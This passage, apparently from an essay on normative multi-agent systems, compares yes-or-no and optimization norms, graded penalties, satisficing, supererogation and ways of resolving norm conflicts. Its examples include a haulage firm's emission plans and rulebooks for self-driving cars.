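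The theorem does apply to the yes-or-no version, which gives 1 point for choosing the best available plan and 0 for any other. When the haulage firm can choose a plan that emits 80 tonnes, the plans that emit 82 and 150 tonnes both score 0. When the 80-tonne plan is unavailable, the 82-tonne plan scores 1 and the 150-tonne plan still scores 0. No fixed reward can value these two plans equally in the first case and differently in the second. An ordinary reward can therefore express the objective across environments, but not the obligation to choose the best option, even though both lead to the same choice of plan.

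The polite guest's norm is modal for the same reason, unless the state description lists the slices on the plate. Ghose and Savarimuthu's repair adds that list, so an ordinary reward can express the norm again.

### Why people who punish need a yes or no

Another argument for keeping boolean rules concerns the people who enforce them. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a market with no police or courts able to impose penalties. One seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance and can punish bad deliveries only by refusing to buy next time.

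Suppose the seller charges €10 for goods that cost €6 to supply, and values each euro of next period's profit at 90 cents today. Cheating one buyer saves €6. If only that buyer then boycotts the seller, the seller loses €4 of profit, worth €3.60 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth €7.20 today, more than cheating saves. The boycott therefore deters cheating only if both buyers join it.

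The buyers do not automatically agree on what counts as cheating. Each has standards for quality, timing, packaging and so on that the other cannot see. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers need a "common logic", a public system that classifies each delivery as wrongful or not. Institutions such as merchant guilds, village elders and the English common law could supply one. A buyer who was not cheated still has a reason to join the boycott, because staying out would suggest that the system no longer suits that buyer. The other buyer would then stop boycotting too, and neither would have any protection.

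If the norm were instead "deliver as well as you can", each buyer would have to estimate how well the seller could have done and decide how large a shortfall deserves a boycott. If one buyer's limit is 5% and the other's is 10%, only the first boycotts over a 7% shortfall, and the seller can ignore a boycott by one buyer.

Yes-or-no norms also help artificial agents learn from each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, placed agents in a simulated world where they gather apples beside a river that gets polluted. One possible norm obliges agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Each norm classifies an agent's past behaviour as compliant or not. Newcomers assume that the others share a set of norms and infer them from behaviour that self-interest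 would not explain. The norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents.

These agents also turn the norms into objectives. Each agent assigns a numerical penalty to violating a norm, multiplies it by the probability that the norm exists, and subtracts the result from its other rewards. The agents share a set of yes-or-no rules, but each privately decides how much a violation matters.

This suggests a reply to the argument from punishment. Only the public verdict has to be yes or no, and it can be based on information that comes in degrees. Hadfield and Weingast's common logic already uses many factors to classify a delivery, and one of them could be how far the seller fell short of the best delivery it could have made. Ghose and Savarimuthu's carbon tribunal could play the same role by announcing whether a firm had done its best, so customers would know whether to boycott it. Buyers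 might not even need a shared verdict if punishments could vary in size. If each buyer cut its orders in proportion to the shortfall it saw, a small disagreement about the shortfall would change the total punishment only slightly.

The reply works less well for deterrence, which requires the seller to predict the verdict. A seller can compare a delivery date with a deadline before shipping, and both buyers can do the same afterwards. A verdict on whether the seller did its best depends on which alternatives the tribunal counts, and the buyers may know little about them. A regulator that relies on customers to punish polluters therefore has a reason to announce a limit in tonnes, even if it wants firms to emit as little as they can.

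## Degrees of compliance, fixed targets and doing enough

A regulator can announce a yes-or-no limit and still vary the penalty with the size of the breach. Ghose and Savarimuthu go further and want compliance itself to come in degrees. Sanctions would be graded to match, so the size of the penalty would depend on how well the agent complied.

### Filing within a reasonable time

The main example is a rule that businesses must file quarterly activity statements "within a reasonable time frame". Nobody can say exactly which day is too late. One solution is to define "reasonable" for the case at hand, for example as 28 days, which turns the rule into an ordinary deadline. The other is to judge the degree to which each business complied. An inspector who still needs a yes-or-no verdict can then set a minimum degree that counts as compliance.

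Suppose the tax office treats filing by day 20 as full compliance, with a degree of 1, and lowers the degree by 0.02 a day until it reaches 0 on day 70. If the largest fine is €100, each day of delay between those dates adds €2. With a 28-day deadline and a flat fine of €100, a business that misses the deadline has no further reason to hurry, because the fine stays the same however late it files. Under the graded fine, it still has a reason to file sooner until day 70. The graded fine also makes errors less serious, since a two-day mistake about when a statement arrived changes the fine by at most €4.

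However, the example mixes lateness with doubt about what counts as late. A degree of 0.7 for a business that files on day 35 could mean that the business was somewhat late or that nobody knows whether day 35 is late. Being somewhat late may justify a €30 fine, but doubt about the meaning of "reasonable" is a reason to clarify the rule. The rule is also not an optimization norm, because filing on day 5 is no more compliant than filing on day 15. Degrees of compliance can therefore be useful for vague boolean norms too.

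### Penalties for agents that did their best

With the railway closed, a medium state is the best the haulage firm can reach. Choosing it complies both locally and globally, but the firm still pays 5 under a valued optimization norm. A firm that could have reached the high state but settled for medium also pays 5, although it did not comply. "Medium" here describes how good the outcome was rather than how well the firm complied.

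One repair is to grade each choice by its distance from the best available option. If m(a) is the emissions of the chosen option and m* is the lowest emissions of any option in the set, the firm's shortfall is m(a) − m*, and full compliance means a shortfall of zero. A designer who uses words instead of tonnes cannot subtract "low" from "medium", but can subtract the penalties. The firm's penalty is then the penalty for the state it reached minus the lowest penalty it could have incurred. With the railway closed, this is 5 − 5 = 0 for the medium state and 10 − 5 = 5 for the low one. The difference is still 5, so the firm has as much reason as before to choose the medium state.

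A proposal by Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, could accommodate this repair. Their norms forbid certain combinations of actions in each state. As future work, they suggest replacing each ban with a cost to every agent, so that agents could still take a destructive action but its high cost would discourage them. Because the cost depends on both the state and the action, and the state determines which actions are available, a designer could base the cost on the shortfall.

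Grading firms by shortfall, the gap between what they emitted and the least they could have emitted, can favour the dirtier of two firms. Suppose one firm emits 50 tonnes when it could have emitted 40, while another emits 90 and could do no better. Only the second passes. At €10 a tonne, a charge on emissions would cost the first firm €500 and the second €900, while a charge on the shortfall would cost the first €100 and the second nothing.

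The repair also weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose the second firm bought equipment that let it emit 40 tonnes. Under a charge on emissions, it would save €500 by using the equipment. Under a charge on the shortfall, it would save nothing, because it already pays nothing, and it would risk owing €500 if it went back to emitting 90 tonnes. A regulator that grades by shortfall therefore has a further reason to impose a duty to search for options.

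Whether it is fair to charge a firm that did its best depends on the purpose of the charge. If each tonne does €10 of harm to other people, €900 is a reasonable charge for 90 tonnes, whoever is to blame. The same charge is unfair as a punishment if the firm broke no norm. A regulator could charge for every tonne and reserve reprimands for avoidable ones. Slavkovik and colleagues separate the steps similarly in their architecture for managing compliance, which monitors behaviour, then assesses the type of disobedience, and then selects a response.

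### Whether fixed targets are fragile

Ghose and Savarimuthu call a numerical target a "fragile construct" because it needs revising whenever conditions change. Economists have compared such targets with a fixed charge per tonne, which is a simple graded penalty. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better.

If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, a charge and a target could achieve the same result. Weitzman assumes that the regulator is unsure what it costs to cut emissions, while the firm can find out. A target fixes the size of the cut, whatever it costs. Under a charge, the firm keeps cutting for as long as this is cheaper than paying, so the regulator knows what the last tonne cut will cost but not how many tonnes the firm will cut. The expected advantage of the charge is approximately:

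Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

- Δ is the expected benefit minus cost under the best charge, less the same figure under the best target.
- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more tonne. It measures the regulator's uncertainty about that cost.
- C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises as the firm cuts more. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes as the firm cuts more. It is normally negative, because each further tonne cut does less good than the one before.

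The charge is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and the target is better when C″ is smaller. Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally if it is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs.

Suppose the regulator expects the best cut to be 10 tonnes, where cutting one more tonne would cost €40 and do €40 of good. It can require a cut of 10 tonnes or charge €40 for each tonne emitted. The marginal cost is equally likely to be €3 higher or €3 lower than expected, so σ² = 9. It rises by €3 with each further tonne cut, so C″ = 3. The table shows what happens if costs turn out higher.

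| B″ | Ideal cut | Cut under the charge | Cut under the target | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.25 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 9 × 2 / 18 = +1 |
| −5 | 9.625 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 9 × (−2) / 18 = −1 |

In the first row, the charge comes closer to the ideal and is worth €1 more on average. In the second, the target comes closer and is worth €1 more. If costs turn out lower, the errors are the same size in the other direction.

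Targets work well where missing them slightly does a lot of damage. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a factory that makes too few ball bearings, leaving workers and machines idle further down the production line. A target can also be easier to check. Inspectors would struggle to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can easily see whether the mine has installed a particular technology. Charges gain an advantage when many producers have independent costs, because those that can cut cheaply then cut more. Weitzman (2019) later showed in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* that the comparison of slopes also holds for several governments that respond to one another's policies, provided their uncertainties are independent.

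Changing costs are therefore not a decisive argument against fixed targets. They also make a fixed charge less accurate, and greater uncertainty about costs increases the advantage of whichever of the two suits the case.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's result depends on charging the same amount for every tonne. They propose a schedule of charges that matches the harm. In the second row of the table, the charge would be €40 a tonne at a cut of 10 tonnes, rising by €5 for each tonne the firm fell short. A firm with the higher costs would then choose the ideal cut of 9.625 tonnes. The regulator needs to know only the harm, or its expected value, because the firm's choice already reflects its costs. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a fixed target is itself an extreme schedule, with no penalty up to the limit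 and a prohibitive one beyond it.

Weitzman had acknowledged that nothing in principle ruled out such schedules, but he thought single prices and quantities were easier to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already read their income tax from a table. The schedule is harder to use with many firms, because the harm from a tonne emitted by one firm can depend on what all the others emit, and a firm does not know that total when it decides how much to emit.

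This partly supports Ghose and Savarimuthu. A schedule based on harm needs no revision when new technology or bad markets change the cost of cutting emissions, but it does when scientists discover that the harm is greater than they thought. A valued optimization norm can include such a schedule, since its penalties can rise at any rate as outcomes get worse.

But the bare instruction to "emit as little as you can" ignores costs. If the firm in the first row could cut up to 20 tonnes, the instruction would require it to cut all 20, with an average loss of about €201 compared with the ideal cut. The average loss is about €1.13 under the target and €0.13 under the charge. The instruction never needs revising, but without some limit on cost it can be much worse than a target that needs revising.

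### What remains permitted

The bare instruction "emit as little as you can" also leaves the haulage firm almost no choice. It permits only one of the firm's 36 plans, while a limit of 100 tonnes permits 11. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006) describes a moral theory with the same structure, in which an action is permissible if and only if no alternative has more valuable consequences. Two actions can both be permissible in such a theory only if they tie for best.

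If closing down is an option, a firm told only to minimize its carbon emissions must close. Under the 100-tonne limit, it may also stay in business.

Supererogation, the philosophers' term for going beyond the call of duty, is also impossible under an optimization norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern debate to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes", and gives the example of someone who jumps on a grenade to save others. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, describes supererogatory acts as optional yet better than other permissible options. Under an optimization norm, no permitted option is better than another, so the haulage firm that emits 80 tonnes has only done its duty. Ghose and Savarimuthu compare the intuitions behind their approach to those in logical studies of supererogation, but no act can be supererogatory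 under their test of compliance.

Some philosophers accept this consequence, holding that the reasons for doing the best possible action outweigh all others, so it must be obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "ought" can recommend as well as require. "You ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition" is advice, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may be binding. A regulator could likewise recommend the lowest possible emissions without requiring them, but it would then need another standard for what it requires.

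### Settling for enough

One candidate is a standard of what is good enough. Herbert Simon set out this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), though as an account of how people choose. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices can do the calculations needed to find the best option. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then look for an option that is sure to lead to a satisfactory one. This approach is now known as satisficing.

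Simon gives the example of a house seller who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. One might object that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answers that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more. Classing prices only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may also be a fair approximation if extra money matters less and less to the seller.

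The method can greatly reduce the work of choosing. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game has about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching for clearly winning positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried. The reduction is smaller for the haulage firm. A program that checks the firm's 36 plans in random order must check all of them to be sure of finding the cleanest, but on average it finds one that emits no more than 100 tonnes after about three.

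A satisficing norm permits every option that reaches the threshold. This restores the firm's freedom to choose, but it makes the norm boolean again, because each plan either reaches the threshold or does not. Ghose and Savarimuthu themselves suggest using thresholds on degrees of compliance to decide whether an organisation has complied sufficiently. A threshold of 100 tonnes would be the kind of numerical target they criticize.

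A relative threshold would adapt better. Suppose the regulator accepts any plan within 10% of the lowest emissions the firm could achieve. With a budget of €27,000, the best plan emits 80 tonnes, so the limit is 88 tonnes and five plans pass. With another €1,000, the best plan emits 70 tonnes, and the limit falls to 77 tonnes without the regulator having to revise the norm. The norm is still boolean, and the regulator again has to know the firm's option set.

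### Doing more than the minimum

A threshold alone makes no distinction between a firm that just reaches it and one that does far better. The philosopher Paul McNamara, in *Doing Well Enough*, combined a threshold with a ranking. His 1996 logic starts from the worlds that are morally acceptable, of which there is always at least one, and ranks them from better to worse. Obligation and permission work as in standard deontic logic, with the acceptable worlds in place of the ideal ones. The ranking adds three further notions:

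- Doing the minimum involves p if p holds in every acceptable world from some level of the ranking downwards.
- Doing the maximum involves p if p holds in every acceptable world from some level upwards.
- It is supererogatory that p if p is permissible and doing the minimum involves not-p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* gives the example of someone who has to contact you on business and can email, phone or visit. If more personal contact is better, emailing is the minimum, visiting is the maximum, and phoning goes beyond duty without being the best option.

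The same logic can classify the haulage firm's plans if the regulator accepts emissions of up to 100 tonnes and regards lower emissions as better.

| Loads by rail | Emissions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | 102 to 150 tonnes | Forbidden |
| 25 | 100 tonnes | The permitted minimum |
| 26 to 34 | 82 to 98 tonnes | Beyond duty, but not the best |
| 35 | 80 tonnes | Beyond duty and the best |

McNamara thinks everyday language already marks these differences. "Must" refers to what is obligatory, "ought" to what the best course involves, and "the least you can do" to the minimum. In these terms, the firm must send at least 25 loads by rail and ought to send 35.

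Standard deontic logic does not distinguish sending exactly 30 loads by rail from painting the lorries blue, because both are optional. In McNamara's logic, the colour is morally indifferent if blue and other colours both occur at every level of the ranking. Sending 30 loads is optional but not indifferent, since it is better than the minimum. If the regulator accepted only the cleanest plans, all the acceptable worlds would have equal emissions. The minimum and maximum would then be the same, and no cut in emissions could go beyond duty.

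### Objections to satisficing

In moral philosophy, satisficing consequentialism requires only that the consequences of an act be good enough. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that philosophers have widely rejected it for more than twenty years because it lets people do worse than they could for no reason. The haulage firm has a reason to send only 25 loads by rail, because sending 35 costs €2,000 more. But if rail cost the same as road, the 100-tonne threshold would still let the firm send only 25. If the firm had already booked 35 loads by rail, the threshold would even let it pay to move ten of them back to lorries.

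Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to avoid this by limiting how much effort morality can demand. As Slater describes the view, there is a ceiling on the willpower a situation requires, and people must do as much good as they can with the effort they make. For the haulage firm, the ceiling could be on spending instead, at €25,000. The firm would not have to spend more than that, but if it chose to spend €26,000, it would have to send 30 loads by rail. Paying to move loads back to lorries would violate the norm. Slater criticizes Chappell's version too. As a norm for the firm, it would also bring optimization back, because the firm would have to minimize emissions for whatever it spent.

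A threshold can also demand too much. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than the maximizing kind, and makes the same argument about scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without requiring any of them. For a firm with few options, a fixed threshold can be stricter than a norm to minimize emissions. With a budget of €24,000, the haulage firm can afford only 20 loads by rail, so its cleanest plan emits 110 tonnes. That plan complies with "emit as little as you can" but exceeds the 100-tonne limit. McNamara's logic rules out this situation, because it requires that there always be an acceptable alternative. A regulator could provide one by requiring firms to emit no more than 100 tonnes or, if they cannot manage that, as little as they can.

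## Conflicts between norms

A trapped delivery robot that must either enter a private garden or block the pavement can keep only one of its two duties. A haulage firm that must minimize both emissions and delivery time faces a different kind of conflict. It can do fairly well on both, but usually cannot do its best on one without doing worse on the other.

### Clashing duties and diverging objectives

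Let g stand for "the robot stays out of gardens" and c for "the robot keeps the pavement clear". The robot's duties are Og and Oc, and neither formula contradicts the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that even Og and O(not g) are not contradictory by themselves, because the opposite of Og is "not Og". The contradiction needs two more principles:

1. Og and Oc both hold.
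2. The robot cannot do both, so if it keeps the pavement clear, it enters a garden.
3. If an obligatory act unavoidably brings something else with it, that is obligatory too. So O(not g) holds.
4. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. So, given Og, O(not g) does not hold.

Step 3 extends the inheritance principle of standard deontic logic from what an act logically implies to what it physically causes. Anyone who accepts both principles must say that the robot never really had two duties. In *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, Goble (2009) finds this awkward because such conflicts seem common.

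The rules themselves can still be consistent in a weaker sense. The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey them all. The robot's rules meet this definition because a robot on an empty road breaks neither.

Two objectives do not contradict each other. "Plan A is the cleanest" and "plan C is the fastest" can both be true, and each objective still ranks every other plan. An objective can even remove a conflict that duties create, as in the trapped robot example, because all options that tie for best comply. Philosophers who deny that there are real dilemmas similarly say that if two people are drowning and a rescuer can save only one, the duty is to save one or the other.

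### Three notions of consistency

Ghose and Savarimuthu treat optimization norms as rankings and define three ways for two of them to be inconsistent:

- **Absolute:** the norms rank some pair of options in opposite orders, whether or not those options are available.
- **Contextual:** the norms rank some pair of options in the current option set in opposite orders.
- **Choice:** no option in the current option set is among the best under both norms.

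They illustrate these with three valued norms. In the haulage firm example, p again stands for "the freight goes by rail" and q stands for "the depot is heated without gas".

| State | First norm | Second norm | Third norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | high | high | medium |
| only q true | medium | medium | low |
| only p true | medium | low | high |
| neither true | low | medium | medium |

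The third column corrects a slip in the original. Ghose and Savarimuthu list the state where p and q are both true twice, once as medium and once as low, and omit the state where only q is true. The table assigns low to the missing state, but their example works equally well with medium and low swapped.

The first two norms differ on one pair of states. The first ranks "only p" above "neither" and the second does the reverse, so they are absolutely inconsistent. If the firm can reach all four states, they are also contextually inconsistent. But both rank "p and q" highest, so they are consistent by the choice test, and the firm can ignore the difference. If the gas-free heating then breaks down, the remaining states are "only p" and "neither", and the two norms rank different ones highest.

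The first and third norms conflict even when the heating works. If the freight already goes by rail and the firm is deciding how to heat the depot, the first norm favours doing without gas and the third favours using it.

Ghose and Savarimuthu consider the absolute test impractical because it requires a list of every option the agent might face. They think the contextual test is rather strict but useful where the options seldom change. The heating example illustrates another advantage of the contextual test. Norms that pass it will still pass if options are removed, because removing options cannot create a new disagreement about those that remain. Norms that pass only the choice test may start to fail it when options are removed.

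The choice test also needs care with more than two norms. Suppose a firm has three routes, a, b and c, and these are the best ones under each of its norms:

- emissions: a and b
- noise: b and c
- delivery time: a and c.

Any two of the three norms share a best route, but no route is best under all three. A program that compares the norms' best routes in pairs therefore finds no conflict. To detect the conflict, the program has to check whether any route is best under all three norms. The contextual test would have found it even when comparing pairs, because the emissions norm ranks a above c and the noise norm ranks c above a.

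### Voting, filtering and weighing

Once the agent has found a conflict, something has to give. For contextual conflicts, Ghose and Savarimuthu suggest majority rule. If more norms prefer one option to another than the reverse, the designer deletes the minority's preference and then combines whatever is left into a single ranking. This can fail with as few as three norms:

| Norm | Best | Middle | Worst |
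|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | a | b | c |
| Noise | b | c | a |
| Delivery time | c | a | b |

The emissions and delivery-time norms both rank route a above route b, overriding the noise norm. Similarly, the emissions and noise norms rank b above c, overriding the delivery-time norm, and the noise and delivery-time norms rank c above a, overriding the emissions norm. The combined ranking places a over b, b over c and c over a. Every route ranks below another, so the agent has no best choice, a problem known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

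Majority rule cannot resolve the haulage firm's conflict either, because its two norms always tie one against one. Ghose and Savarimuthu also allow conflicts to be resolved by other criteria that depend on the application, or by asking the user.

A second approach is to discard only the options that are not Pareto-optimal. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better on one objective and at least as good on all the rest. Of the haulage firm's four plans, the method removes only plan D (140 tonnes, 9 days), because plan B (82 tonnes, 4 days) is better on both objectives. Plan A (80 tonnes, 10 days), plan B and plan C (150 tonnes, 3 days) remain, and the method does not rank them. It removes none of the three routes in the voting example. Ghose and Savarimuthu accept this limitation and have the system show the remaining options to a person. Asking a person is more practical for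 a haulage firm planning its month than for a car with half a second to brake.

A weighted sum, like the one for the polite guest, does give an answer, but the answer again depends on the scales. If a tonne and a day each count as one point, plan B wins with the lowest total, 86 points against 90 for A. If delivery times are recorded in minutes instead, with the same plans and weights, plan C wins with 4,470 points against 5,842 for B.

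Even with a sensible scale, a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a council scores three bus timetables from 0 to 10 for each of two villages. The first timetable scores (10, 0), the second (0, 10) and the third (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first village has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the third timetable never wins. A council that wanted neither village to go without a bus would have to use another objective, such as maximizing the lower of the two scores.

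### When an objective meets a ban

An optimization norm can also conflict with a boolean one. In Ghose and Savarimuthu's definition, this happens when every best option in the current set violates the boolean norm, so whether the two norms conflict depends on the option set.

When an optimization norm conflicts with a boolean norm, one proposed solution is to keep the boolean norm and change the optimization norm, which is called relaxation. The designer alters the ranking so that at least one permitted option becomes a best option. The alteration must be minimal, meaning that making only some of the same changes would not achieve this.

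Suppose the haulage firm can emit 80, 82, 84 or 86 tonnes by sending 35, 34, 33 or 32 loads by rail, and a new law limits each firm to 33 rail loads. The two cleanest plans are now illegal. The designer deletes the preferences for 80 tonnes over 84 and for 82 over 84, so that no plan ranks above the 84-tonne plan.

However, the definition also allows a relaxation that leads to needlessly high emissions. The designer could instead promote the 86-tonne plan by deleting the three preferences that place other plans above it. Neither set of deletions contains the other, so both count as minimal. Choosing the relaxation with the fewest deletions would select the 84-tonne plan. So would leaving the ranking alone and removing the illegal plans from the option set, which seems simpler. The firm needs the law to exclude the illegal 80-tonne plan anyway, because that plan is still one of the best options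 after either relaxation.

Relaxing a norm changes what it requires, whereas violating it means failing to meet the requirement. Once the designer has promoted the 84-tonne plan, a firm that emits 84 tonnes complies, but one that emits 86 tonnes violates the relaxed norm because 84 still ranks above 86. The distinction is useful only if the firm cannot relax the norm on its own after the event, because otherwise it could excuse almost any plan.

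Human drivers who break a traffic rule to prevent a greater harm can plead necessity, a legal defence that admits the breach and justifies it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of work on automated driving, reports attempts to encode this idea, so that a car with no lawful option picks the lesser violation. Relaxation cannot help such a car, or the trapped robot, because every option breaks a ban and there is no permitted one to promote.

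### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled those cases. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible course of events a number, zero or higher, for how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules, with some ranked above others.

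Censi and colleagues don't treat an outcome as infeasible because it breaks a rule, since a self-driving car must still choose the least terrible option when every option is terrible. They therefore focus mostly on what the car should do once it has to break a rule. A limit of 45 km/h could score 0 if the car never exceeds it and 1 otherwise, but a car that had to speed for a moment would then score 1 whether or not it slowed down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed.

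The two scores can rank the same two cars differently. If the limit is 45 km/h, a car that does 50 km/h for 10 seconds has a higher first score, which is time over the limit, than one that does 90 km/h for 4 seconds. The second score multiplies that time by the excess speed, so the slower car gets 10 × 5 = 50 and the faster one 4 × 45 = 180.

To compare two courses of events x and y, the rulebook uses this definition:

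- x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

For option x to be preferred to another, it must do better on a more important rule wherever it does worse. Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. The car can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double solid line and hit nothing. Swerving does worse on the rule about the line but better on the rule against collisions, which ranks higher, so the car swerves.

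If another vehicle is coming the other way, swerving also causes a collision, and that collision is the car's fault. Censi and colleagues tested a similar case, in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the planned path swerved because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault higher, the planned path stayed in the lane.

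When the rules are ranked in a single order, the definition amounts to lexicographic priority, with each rule only breaking ties left by the rules above it. But a rulebook can leave two rules unranked relative to each other. For example, if a parked vehicle blocks part of the lane, one path might squeeze past it within the lane, while another crosses the lane boundary to leave more room. If neither lane keeping nor clearance ranks higher, the rulebook does not rank the two paths, and the manufacturer can choose. Ranking lane keeping higher selects the first path, and ranking clearance higher selects the second.

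A rule of this sort has a point of full compliance, like a boolean norm, and beyond that point it requires as little violation as possible, like an optimization norm. If the bans all rank above the objectives and the car can respect every ban, a rulebook gives the same result as Ghose and Savarimuthu's approach, since the objectives are used only to choose among lawful options. The results differ when the car cannot respect every ban, or when someone has ranked an objective above a ban.

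Letting a prohibition yield to another norm can be useful or dangerous. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026), a set of driving tests built around rulebooks, suggests that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. It also describes a Waymo car that swerved, nearly into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. Few people would object to either, but the paper also mentions a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put passenger comfort above the same rule. A ban that never yields would have kept the Tesla in its lane, but it would have made the other two cases worse.

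Someone has to decide which rules take priority. Censi and colleagues estimate that a full rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would have about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. They argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should set the order of the safety and liability rules.

### The case against adding up violations

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, object to the simpler design of giving every violation points and minimizing the total, much as a system of fines does, because enough minor violations would then outweigh a grave one. Their example is classified information, where revealing one document at a higher classification is supposed to be worse than revealing any number at a lower one. If leaking a secret document adds 100 points and leaking a restricted one adds 1, an agent would leak the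 secret document rather than 101 restricted ones.

They also appeal to the legal principle of fair labelling, under which offences are categorised by seriousness, for example as felonies or misdemeanours. Courts set sanctions after a violation, in light of the circumstances, so an agent often knows in advance only that one violation is worse than another. It then lacks the knowledge to assign precise numbers to them.

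Larger weights can solve the problem if each rule counts only once. Chang and colleagues use a score in which a rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With one rule at the top, one below it and two equal rules at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. The penalty for breaking the top rule is 8, while the penalty for breaking all the others is only 6. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies the same idea to rewards, so that satisfying one rule gives a larger reward than satisfying all the rules below it. But such a score ignores how badly or how often the car breaks each rule, which violation measures were meant to capture.

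When violations come in degrees, fixed weights work only if the degrees have limits. For the haulage firm's four plans, a score of 8 points per tonne plus 1 per day always puts emissions first, because delivery times differ by at most 7 days and emissions by at least 2 tonnes. If both quantities can take any value on a continuous scale, no score of any kind can always put emissions first, a known result cited in *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024). Each emissions figure would need its own interval of scores to separate fast deliveries from slow ones, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible emissions figures than fractions.

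Even after ranking the rules, a designer must decide how to combine violations of a single rule. Suppose one car passes half a metre too close to another vehicle once, and a second car passes 10 centimetres too close ten times. The first car did worse if we compare their largest violations, but the second did worse if we add the violations up, because its total is one metre. Chang and colleagues normally use the largest violation for clearance rules. In their data on human judgements of driving, switching to the sum changed the preferred path in only six comparisons.

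### What strict priority costs

Lexicographic priority has the opposite fault to adding up, because no gain on a lower norm can make up for even a small loss on a higher one. If emissions come first, the haulage firm has to choose plan A over plan B, and its customers wait six more days to save 2 tonnes. Delivery time matters only when plans tie on emissions, which will almost never happen if the emissions figures are precise enough.

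The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to ranking moral rules. Preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. But the harm is sometimes mild and the promise sometimes very important, so neither rule should always take priority. Alexy likewise describes how a court that weighs two constitutional rights reaches different results in different circumstances.

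In driving, the right order of priority among rules seems to depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues compared a fixed order of rule groups with people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenes. The fixed order matched those preferences about 81% of the time. Choosing a separate order for each scene, with safety-critical rules always first, raised this to about 86%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because they picked each order to fit the judgements it was then scored on. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the fixed order favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves.

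A designer can soften strict priority by giving the higher norm a threshold. Suppose the firm's first norm counts only tonnes above 100. Plans A and B then both score zero, delivery time breaks the tie, and the firm chooses B. The second norm has influence here only because of the cut-off, a feature that Ghose and Savarimuthu dislike in numerical targets. Gasparini and colleagues mention another possibility for future work, ranking sets of violations instead of single ones. A designer could then say that one violation is worse than either of two others but not as bad as both together.

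Strict priority also takes a lot of computation. The direct method is to optimize the top norm, hold that result fixed, optimize the next norm, and continue down the list. A car has to repeat the whole sequence every time it replans. Penlington and colleagues point out that this method can also miss better plans. Many solvers improve a plan in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a much better plan exists elsewhere. Lower norms might have steered the search towards that plan, but the method doesn't use them until it has finished optimizing the top one. Their alternative starts with all the norms in one weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights on the lower norms towards zero, so the strict order applies only at the end.

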